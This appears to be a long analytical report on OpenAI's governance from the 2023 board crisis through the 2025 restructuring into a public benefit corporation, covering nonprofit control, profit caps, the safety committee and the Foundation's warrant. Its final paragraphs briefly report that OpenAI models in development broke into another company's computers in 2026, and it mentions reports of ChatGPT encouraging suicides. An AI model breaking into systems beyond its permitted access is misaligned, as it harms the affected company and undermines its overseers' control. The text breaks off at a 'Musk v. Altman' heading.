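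The argument explains the directors' weakness better than it explains the dispute. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened. Staff and Microsoft wanted the chief executive back, and the evidence that has emerged since does not show them demanding a particular unsafe product that the board had refused. But a board that cannot dismiss its chief executive will find it hard to make that person give up profit for safety, so the result still matters for any later conflict between the two.

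*Amoral Drift* also considers remedies. A developer could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and some harms might appear decades after employees had received their shares. The developer could also borrow money and pay staff in cash. Legal scholars have designed debt that a company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either would make mission drift expensive for existing shareholders, but few investors would lend billions on such terms.

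Fried and Reiter worry more that guardians will give up too much profit. They use that risk to explain why Anthropic lets a large enough majority of its investors dismiss its guardians, a provision they call a "kill switch". OpenAI's investors had no such right in 2023, but the staff's threat had much the same effect. That should reassure investors who fear an overbearing board. It also means OpenAI's guardians were much less secure than their legal powers suggested.

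Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, doubts that any internal arrangement is enough. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) draws five lessons and a "dire warning" from the affair. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes his conclusion that creative governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". The events of November support him in one respect, since a government could apply the same safety rule to OpenAI and Microsoft, whereas OpenAI's board would have had no authority over what its staff built after moving to Microsoft.

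## The plan to end nonprofit control and the case against it, 2024 to mid-2025

After Altman's return in November 2023, the nonprofit still had legal control of OpenAI's business, and investors could not vote for its directors. A year later, investors were offering billions of dollars on condition that OpenAI change its structure. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 but still intended to remove the limits on investors' profits.

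### Money with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly demand their money back with 10% interest, about $8 billion in total, if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cited reports that OpenAI had also promised the investors that it would free the business from the nonprofit's operational control by the same deadline.

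The next round, which valued OpenAI at $300 billion, was much larger and had a closer deadline. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that the $40 billion investment, led by the Japanese technology group SoftBank, depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion of it if it missed the deadline.

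OpenAI (2025) confirmed the general terms, but not the sums, in a court filing against Musk on 9 April. If OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure, some investors could withdraw from funding commitments and others could get their money back with interest. OpenAI said that training GPT-4 had taken 67 times as much computing power as training GPT-3, and that costs were still rising. Its main competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary shares, while OpenAI could offer only capped rights to future profits.

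The conditions are good evidence that investors disliked OpenAI's structure, but they don't show which part. Investors could have objected to the capital structure, which capped their returns, without minding who appointed the directors.

The deadlines also put pressure on the nonprofit's board, which had to judge whether restructuring would serve the mission when a refusal could now cost the business more than $25 billion. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which opposed the plan, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to find out whether the board had formally approved funding on these terms, and what information it had at the time.

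### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) published its proposal to turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its financial rights for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would hire its own leaders and staff to fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

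OpenAI gave three reasons for the plan. Investors wanted to back the company but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. The nonprofit also could not easily do much besides control the company, whereas OpenAI said the plan would make it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

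The plan would have weakened the mission's legal position. Under the 2019 agreements the mission came before profit, but a PBC's directors only have to balance it against other interests. The nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI's post did not mention the profit caps, the reservation of AGI for the nonprofit or the Charter's promise to assist a rival close to building AGI. Fortune (2024) expected the caps and the special treatment of AGI to change.

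Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He asked how OpenAI would distribute voting rights, and worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company". Under the plan, OpenAI's nonprofit would have stopped controlling the business and instead held a minority of its shares, spending the proceeds on other causes. Grants for schools and hospitals might do a great deal of good but would not make AI models safer.

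### The May 2025 reversal

Opposition became more organised in April 2025. A coalition of about 60 members, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April. It asked him to take legal action to make OpenAI account for its charitable assets before restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the nonprofit of allowing others to divert those assets for private profit.

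Two days later, twelve former OpenAI employees sought permission to file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. On 17 April the Not for Private Gain letter asked both attorneys general to stop the plan. Its signatories included Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists who had described amoral drift, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The business would still become a PBC, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder. Altman and Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The attorneys general could have sued to stop the restructuring, so their view probably mattered most.

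| | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit, through a company it owns | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, chosen by the nonprofit |
| Place of the mission | Ahead of profit | Balanced against profit | Balanced against profit, unless the charter says otherwise |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Not stated; reportedly uncapped | Uncapped |
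| The nonprofit's financial interest | A small stake and all profits above the caps | Shares in the PBC | Shares in the PBC |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not stated | Not stated |
| The nonprofit's own work | Mainly control of the business | Grants and charitable programmes | Control, grants and charitable programmes |

Altman wrote to staff that the caps had made sense when one AGI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not now that there were many. This is a weak reason to abolish them, because if many companies share the market, OpenAI is less likely to earn enough to reach its caps, so they should cost investors less. Competition is a better argument about fundraising, since a developer with many rivals cannot easily persuade investors to accept unusual terms.

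### Whether investors needed the nonprofit to give up control

OpenAI's lawyers set out its revised case in a letter to Bonta on 15 May, in reply to the petition. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that the problem that had led to the capped-profit company in 2019 had become worse. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year and Meta up to $65 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary equity. If OpenAI fell behind, a few companies without a charitable mission might control AGI.

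Not for Private Gain had already answered most of this in April, when OpenAI made a similar argument in court. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and building it first is only one way to do that. Staying competitive therefore helps the mission only if the world would be better off with OpenAI in the lead than with a rival. The letter's signatories doubted this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests to meet a release date, broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team, and lobbied privately against regulation it supported in public. They argued that the best reason to prefer OpenAI was the nonprofit's duty to humanity, which the December plan would have removed from the business.

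OpenAI had also warned that China might build AGI first. *Not for Private Gain* replied that OpenAI could offer its staff, computers and technology to another American developer or to the US government. The Charter allows for helping a rival under some conditions. But this reply would persuade OpenAI's leaders only if they thought another developer was at least as trustworthy as they were, and the founders had never been inclined to think so.

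A more damaging objection was that OpenAI had not explained why simpler shares required the nonprofit to give up control. A company can issue ordinary shares while a charity elects its board. OpenAI had said that the existing structure prevented the board from directly considering investors' interests. Not for Private Gain answered that the board could already consider them when that helped the mission, for instance by paying investors enough to raise money for research. The structure was meant to stop the board from putting investors ahead of the mission, and it did.

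OpenAI largely conceded this point when it decided to keep nonprofit control. Altman said on 5 May that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a fully normal company, but that the new plan was "well over the bar" of what it needed. *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) reports that he still expected a large investment from SoftBank. If he was right, OpenAI had been prepared to end the nonprofit's control even though it didn't need to do so to raise the money. His statement is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI needed to remove the profit caps, because the May plan did remove them.

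### What kind of control the nonprofit would keep

By mid-May, OpenAI and its critics agreed that the nonprofit should have control but disagreed about what control meant. OpenAI told Bonta that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for major decisions, including a change of mission or a sale of the company. OpenAI argued that the petition therefore opposed a plan that no longer existed.

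A follow-up letter of 12 May by Not for Private Gain (2025) explained why appointing directors gives the nonprofit less control than managing the business. Suppose the PBC's directors release a profitable model that the nonprofit considers too risky. The nonprofit can dismiss them, but their replacements will owe the same duties to shareholders, other affected people and the public benefit, and might conclude that those duties require the same decision. The agreement governing the capped-profit company had avoided this problem by placing the mission above any obligation to make a profit.

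This argument somewhat overstates how often the law would leave the directors no choice. A PBC's directors have wide discretion, and the nonprofit could choose people who would give the mission the most weight. But the law would also protect directors who gave the mission little weight. Not for Private Gain proposed writing the mission's priority into the PBC's charter. The final terms in October 2025 did this for safety and security decisions.

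Attorneys general supervise how a charity's directors use their powers, so when the nonprofit managed the business, attorneys general could also question how it did so. They would have less to supervise if the nonprofit could only appoint directors and approve some decisions. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press had read OpenAI's list of promised powers and still thought the mission would play "a much weaker role".

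Taylor told reporters that the PBC's first directors would probably be the nonprofit's existing directors. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's board would then matter only if those directors were willing to dismiss themselves or one another.

OpenAI argued that it was not unusual for a charity and a business to work together for public and private benefit. Its example was Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla shows that a charity can own a large technology business, but the comparison is imperfect because the foundation owns the whole company, so there are no outside shareholders who would gain if Mozilla neglected its mission.

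### The former employees' argument

The former employees gave a different reason for preserving nonprofit control: OpenAI had used it to recruit them. Their brief called this control critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent. They argued that removing it would "fundamentally violate" the mission, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). On this view, OpenAI could not abandon its promise of nonprofit control after receiving years of work from people who might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

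One of them, Todor Markov, went further and declared that OpenAI had used its Charter as "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic people while placing no real check on its growth. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but had a large part of his savings in OpenAI equity. He told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

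OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and that Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, were PBCs too. Not for Private Gain argued that OpenAI had promised more than its competitors and had benefited from the promise, so OpenAI should not be free to drop it under the commercial pressure it was meant to resist. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI was a fair reply to anyone who thought PBCs were unfit to build AGI, but the paper did not claim that.

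The judge declined to accept the former employees' brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. OpenAI nevertheless quoted it in its letter to Bonta, citing their description of the 2019 structure as a "fundamental safeguard" to show how well it had protected the mission. The quotation also supports the former employees' objection to the December plan, which would have removed the safeguard.

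### Could money replace control?

The plan's opponents wanted different remedies. The petitioners wanted Bonta to value the nonprofit's assets properly and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. Public Citizen wanted the nonprofit dissolved and thought well over $30 billion should go to other charities. Both would have let the nonprofit lose control if the public received enough money in return.

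Not for Private Gain argued that no price could be high enough to justify selling the nonprofit's control, because the nonprofit existed to make AGI safe and beneficial and already controlled one of the few organisations likely to build it. The letter compared the December plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the money on other good causes.

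A charity with $100 billion could still pay for more AI safety research than all existing donors combined, campaign for regulation or buy shares in several developers. Not for Private Gain argued, however, that money could no longer buy as much influence as the nonprofit already had. This is plausible, because the leading developers are very expensive and few of them would sell a charity the power to stop a release. OpenAI also proposed to spend the money on health, education and science, which would have done little to replace that influence.

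The events of November 2023 are a better reason to doubt that control was priceless. The nonprofit's directors used their most important power and had to reverse their decision within five days. If staff and suppliers can overrule the board, an endowment might achieve more than the right to appoint directors. But control also gave the attorneys general a way to supervise the business, and an endowment would not.

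### How much the nonprofit should receive

A charity that gives up an asset should receive at least its fair market value. Under the December plan, OpenAI's nonprofit would have exchanged its small ordinary stake and given up its right to profits above the caps, its control of the business and probably its authority over AGI. Only the stake was easy to price, because investors had recently bought something similar.

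In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit's new stake would be worth about $30 billion. Not for Private Gain compares this figure with two valuations of OpenAI. The stake was about 19% of the $157 billion at which investors had valued the company three months earlier, but only about 9% of the $340 billion valuation it was then reportedly seeking. If the nonprofit had negotiated a fixed 19%, its shares would have been worth about $65 billion at the higher valuation. A charity that agrees to a fixed sum while the company's value is rising can lose half its share before the deal is complete.

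The right to profits above the caps was much harder to value. It would probably be worth nothing, but it could be worth trillions of dollars if OpenAI built AGI. For illustration, if the nonprofit had a 1% chance of receiving $10 trillion, the right would have an expected value of $100 billion, before discounting for the years of waiting. At a 0.1% chance, it would be $10 billion. The nonprofit's fair share depends heavily on which probability is closer to the truth, and no financial adviser can reliably tell them apart.

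Control had no clear price either. An investor would pay for it mainly to raise profits, whereas the nonprofit needed it so that it could sometimes reduce them. The most an investor would pay is therefore a poor measure of what the mission would lose. Not for Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not offered to pay anything for control. The company had proposed only to exchange the nonprofit's existing economic interest for shares, so the promised wealth would come from what the nonprofit already owned.

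On 10 February 2025, Musk's lawyer sent the board a $97.375 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets from a group of investors that included xAI. The offer was more than three times the reported $30 billion. The board unanimously rejected it four days later.

OpenAI called the bid a sham and said in a court filing that the investors had provided no evidence of financing and had not examined the business. Ron Baron, one of Musk's backers, said on television that he had done little work on the bid and had committed $5 million. OpenAI also argued that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. Musk's lawyers offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, which suggests that Musk cared more about blocking the plan than about buying the assets.

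For these reasons, the bid is weak evidence of what the nonprofit's assets were worth. A competitor might also pay extra to weaken OpenAI or take its technology, and a charity's board could properly refuse to sell to a buyer it did not trust with the mission. But the refusal made OpenAI's own plan harder to justify. If the nonprofit's control was too important to sell to Musk for $97 billion, the board needed a good reason to give it up to other investors for nothing.

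In its May letter, OpenAI said that the bid would have been irrelevant even if genuine, because the nonprofit was now keeping control. It also rejected the petition's claim that anyone had diverted charitable assets. It argued that those assets were mainly the nonprofit's financial stakes in the capped-profit company, which the nonprofit had received in 2019 in return for property that an independent adviser had valued.

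This met the demand to put a price on the nonprofit's control, at least if its new powers were as strong as its old ones. It did not settle the value of the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps, which OpenAI had listed in its letter as one of the nonprofit's main assets. The nonprofit would still exchange that right for ordinary shares, and on 5 May Taylor declined to say how many. The final terms gave it a stake worth about $130 billion, but outsiders could not check whether the exchange was fair because OpenAI had not published the details of the caps.

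## The settlement with the attorneys general, October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed its restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in court, in return for twenty concessions. The agreements let the Foundation choose OpenAI Group's directors and halt the release of its models, but also allowed OpenAI to remove the caps on investors' profits.

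Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun reviewing OpenAI's plans a year earlier. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. She wanted the mission to come before investors' money and the nonprofit to keep control. She also wanted the exchange to treat the nonprofit fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

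Both attorneys general also used their power over charities to press OpenAI about its products. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, they told the board that the recent deaths were "unacceptable". Obsolete quotes their warning that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement. They would have needed some other law to demand this of an ordinary company, which has no charitable mission.

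### Who owns OpenAI Group and who chooses its directors

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. They all own the same type of ordinary stock, with uncapped returns.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of shares, Class N stock. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the holder of this stock the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the power to remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board.

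OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines, sell the company or sell material assets. With some exceptions, it also needs that approval to create new stock that carries a vote for directors. The Foundation keeps these rights only while it holds the Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not for Private Gain, which cites OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for it, so it could not pass without Microsoft's support. OpenAI Group's board had eight members at closing, so shareholders could have removed at most two in a year, and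 the Foundation would have chosen their replacements.

This makes it hard for investors to take over the board. But *Not for Private Gain* objects that they could still try to remove individual directors who seem too devoted to the mission. The Foundation's ability to block a removal will also weaken if new share issues reduce its 26% stake.

A bigger weakness is that the two boards were almost identical. Every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". People who know the business well may also supervise it better than the distant outside directors of 2023 did. But the overlap makes the Foundation unlikely to use its power to dismiss the Group's directors.

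Not for Private Gain argues that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N stock would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a Financial Times report from February 2025, when Musk was bidding for the nonprofit's assets. The newspaper reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit and suggested that the company might want them to fend off a takeover. The stock can therefore protect either the mission or the management, depending on whom the directors serve.

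The agreements deal with this conflict of loyalties in three ways:

- Within a year, a second director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this requirement by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers.
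- Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, which means that they are not employees or managers and have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment".

OpenAI Group's board decides who meets this test of independence. Obsolete notes that three of the directors whom OpenAI called independent (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi) ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to gain from its success. An outsider might question the independence of four of the eight directors, including Altman, who is an employee.

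### Safety and security decisions

The strongest protection for the mission is a clause in OpenAI Group's charter. When its directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They therefore may not weigh the danger of releasing a model against the profit, as the directors of a typical PBC could.

Directors might still count commercial interests indirectly. Since the Charter makes staying at the cutting edge part of the mission, a director could sincerely argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or that the lost revenue would have paid for safety research. The clause stops directors from trading safety for shareholders' gain, but they can still believe that OpenAI's commercial success is good for humanity.

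For decisions outside safety and security, the directors only have to balance the mission against other interests, as in any PBC. Subscription pricing plainly belongs in this category. Not for Private Gain criticizes the fact that lobbying apparently does too, even though a company can greatly affect safety by opposing regulation. The agreements do not fully define "safety and security", so OpenAI has some room to decide which rule applies.

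The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt its release. It can do either even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over actions that relate to safety and security. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

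These powers mostly preserved an existing arrangement. The California memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with earlier practice and traces the committee's authority to a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. OpenAI has not published that resolution, and Not for Private Gain (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed the contract's terms either. Outsiders therefore know the committee can halt a release, but not exactly which other decisions need its approval.

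The agreements bar the committee's chair, initially Kolter, from being a director of OpenAI Group, but they don't bar the other members. At closing, any other member was also a director of the company, whose product the committee might have to stop. The chair can attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and receives everything its directors receive, including information about safety and security.

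### What the attorneys general can see and enforce

The restructuring agreements require more openness than Delaware's law on public benefit corporations does. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to do so twice a year.

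The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

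OpenAI Group also promised to give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The access could be valuable, because a charity with few employees cannot supervise a large AI developer without people who understand the technology. But the near-identical boards weaken this right too, because most of the directors who would settle a disagreement also run the company.

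The Charter survived in a weaker form. Delaware describes OpenAI Group as using the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, while the California memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and calls it a description of those principles. Not for Private Gain cites a lawyer in Jennings's office, quoted in the Financial Times, who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But it notes that OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation omits the Charter's promise to assist a rival close to building AGI, and argues that the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally.

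The attorneys general have less to supervise than before, as critics of the May plan had predicted, but they can now enforce specific promises. It is much easier to prove that an annual report is missing than that a director gave too little weight to humanity's interests. Not for Private Gain suggests that the regular meetings could also lead to more oversight in practice.

### Microsoft's new rights

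Microsoft could also have blocked the restructuring, and it obtained better terms on AGI. OpenAI's sole right to declare that it had built AGI gave it possible leverage over Microsoft, which was reportedly worried that OpenAI would make that declaration too early (Fortune, 2025).

The new agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. It also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to the models' architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because the agreement did not count these as research methods.

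In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI could develop some products with other companies. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, nearly twice the value of the Foundation's stake. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it would have to stay within limits on computing power, though these were much higher than leading models then needed.

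The two companies changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, but the total would be capped. The Decoder reports that this removed the AGI clause.

The nonprofit had therefore lost its authority over AGI in two steps. The Foundation can still halt an unsafe release, but it has no separate right to decide who should have AGI or profit from it. *Not for Private Gain* calls this a "poignant loss", though it accepts that such a right might have been hard to reconcile with a stock-market listing.

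### The three structures compared

Not for Private Gain compared the October outcome with the old structure and the December 2024 proposal. On most points, the outcome lies between them:

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of the mission | Above profit in all decisions | Balanced against profit at best | The only consideration in safety and security; balanced against profit elsewhere |
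| Control | The nonprofit managed the business | The nonprofit would have had a minority shareholder's vote | The Foundation appoints directors, can remove them and can halt releases |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right for the Foundation |
| Profits above the caps | All to the nonprofit | None reserved for the nonprofit | No caps |
| The nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or about 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

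The nonprofit's stake is the exception, because 26% is larger than either of the earlier percentages. Whether the Foundation is better off financially depends on what the profits above the caps would have been worth.

### Exchanging capped profits for shares

Let *C* be the most that investors and staff could have received under all their caps, and let *V* be what OpenAI eventually turns out to be worth. If *V* is larger than *C*, the nonprofit would formerly have received about *V* − *C*. It now holds 26% of the company, or 0.26*V*. The exchange leaves it worse off when:

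*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, or *V* > *C*/0.74

The nonprofit loses from the exchange once OpenAI is worth more than about $405 billion if *C* is $300 billion, or about $1.351 trillion if *C* is $1 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed *C*. The formula excludes the warrant and the nonprofit's small earlier stake.

| Eventual value of OpenAI | Old right if *C* is $300 billion | Old right if *C* is $1 trillion | 26% of the shares |
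|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $200 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation gains from the exchange if OpenAI does moderately well and loses if it does extraordinarily well. Even a small chance of extraordinary success can determine whether the exchange was fair. Suppose *C* is $1 trillion and OpenAI will end up worth either $500 billion or $5 trillion. The old right was worth more on average if the chance of the higher value was above about 4.6%.

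The comparison favours OpenAI more if the caps were rising. Some were reportedly due to increase by 20% a year from 2025. If *C* started at $300 billion and grew at that rate, it would reach about $1.9 trillion after ten years, and the nonprofit would lose from the exchange only if OpenAI were then worth more than $2.5 trillion.

The Foundation can also use its shares much sooner. The old right would have paid nothing until investors had reached their caps, which might have taken decades. Taylor (2025), OpenAI's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Money to make AI safer is probably worth more before AGI than after it, so a charity might reasonably accept a smaller sum to get it earlier.

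The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* is the harshest criticism of the price. It argues that the nonprofit traded most of the rights to OpenAI's profits for a minority of the shares. He estimated that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Obsolete reports that he thought control alone justified a stake of 20% to 40%.

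His estimate for control seems too high for the deal OpenAI made, because the Foundation kept the power to choose the directors, which is most of what a buyer would pay extra for. His argument about the profits is harder to answer without knowing the caps. California's attorney general relied partly on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously.

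### The warrant

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later on terms fixed in advance. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The Foundation gets more shares the further the price exceeds that target, but OpenAI has not said how many.

The warrant returns some of the extraordinary profits that the Foundation gave up when OpenAI removed the caps. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI's value reached $5 trillion. If the warrant were worth $300 billion then, the Foundation would have $1.6 trillion in total. Under the old structure, it would have had about $4 trillion if *C* were $1 trillion, so the warrant would replace only a small part of what the Foundation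 gave up.

OpenAI's tax filing gives a rough idea of what the warrant was worth at the end of 2025. The Foundation had $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Those rights are probably the warrant. If so, it was worth about as much as another 5% of the company. The Foundation started the year with about $14 million on hand (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026).

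Not for Private Gain objects that the warrant rewards speed. The Foundation is supposed to stop a dangerous release, but it may lose a lot of money if OpenAI grows too slowly. If the share price rises by 17% a year, it will be about 10.5 times its starting level after 15 years, and the warrant will pay. If a safety pause keeps the price flat for one of those years, the price will reach only about nine times its starting level, and the warrant will pay nothing.

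The strength of this objection depends partly on when OpenAI measures the price. Not for Private Gain describes the target as a tenfold rise within 15 years, which could reward a brief surge at any time. OpenAI says the price is measured at the end of the 15 years, so rushing out a product in 2027 would help only if the company were still worth more in 2040. A serious accident could also destroy the warrant's value, which gives the Foundation a financial reason for caution.

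The old structure had a similar problem, since the nonprofit received large sums only if OpenAI was enormously profitable. But its right to profits above the caps had no such deadline, so a delay would not have cancelled it. The SSC's members do not personally receive the warrant's proceeds, and they are allowed to consider only the mission in safety decisions. They could still be tempted to think that hundreds of billions of dollars for charity would serve the mission better than a few months of extra testing.

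### How OpenAI and its critics judged the result

OpenAI claims that its new structure is "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Taylor argued that the mission and the business now advance together, because the company's success raises the value of the Foundation's shares and gives it more money to spend on charitable work. The Foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience, or practical ways to reduce the risks from AI, but gave no timetable.

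This defence works well for philanthropy and less well for safety. A more profitable OpenAI can pay for more medical research. But the Foundation's control matters most when the profitable choice is the dangerous one, and its shares then give it a financial reason to make that choice. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions exists because profit does not always advance the mission.

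Not for Private Gain said that OpenAI's restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission" but was a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal. Obsolete similarly described a win on governance relative to that proposal but an enormous loss on the profit caps. Todor Markov, a former employee who had opposed the original plan, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected. He thought the overlap between the boards mattered somewhat less because the Foundation's directors still owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce.

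Others saw little value in the concessions. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's wider point. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought OpenAI might be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history" because it had given up so much of what the public was due.

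Obsolete also suggests that politics may have influenced the result, since both attorneys general are elected. OpenAI executives had told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it could not restructure, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The first numbered commitment in the California memorandum is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and Bonta listed it among his achievements in a statement to Fortune. Jobs seem to have mattered to him, but the attorneys general also won powers over safety that OpenAI had not offered in December 2024.

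In November 2025 Not for Private Gain called on the Foundation to hire full-time staff and outside experts to help the SSC use those powers, arguing that part-time directors could not realistically supervise a company with thousands of employees. It also called for the Foundation to appoint a chief executive independent of OpenAI Group, which would rule out Altman.

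## Musk's lawsuit fails and the nonprofit's oversight is tested, 2026

Six months after the restructuring, a jury heard Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He lost because he had sued too late, and no court has decided whether the claim was true. OpenAI's new safeguards were tested that summer, when models it was developing broke into another company's computers.

### Musk v. Altman

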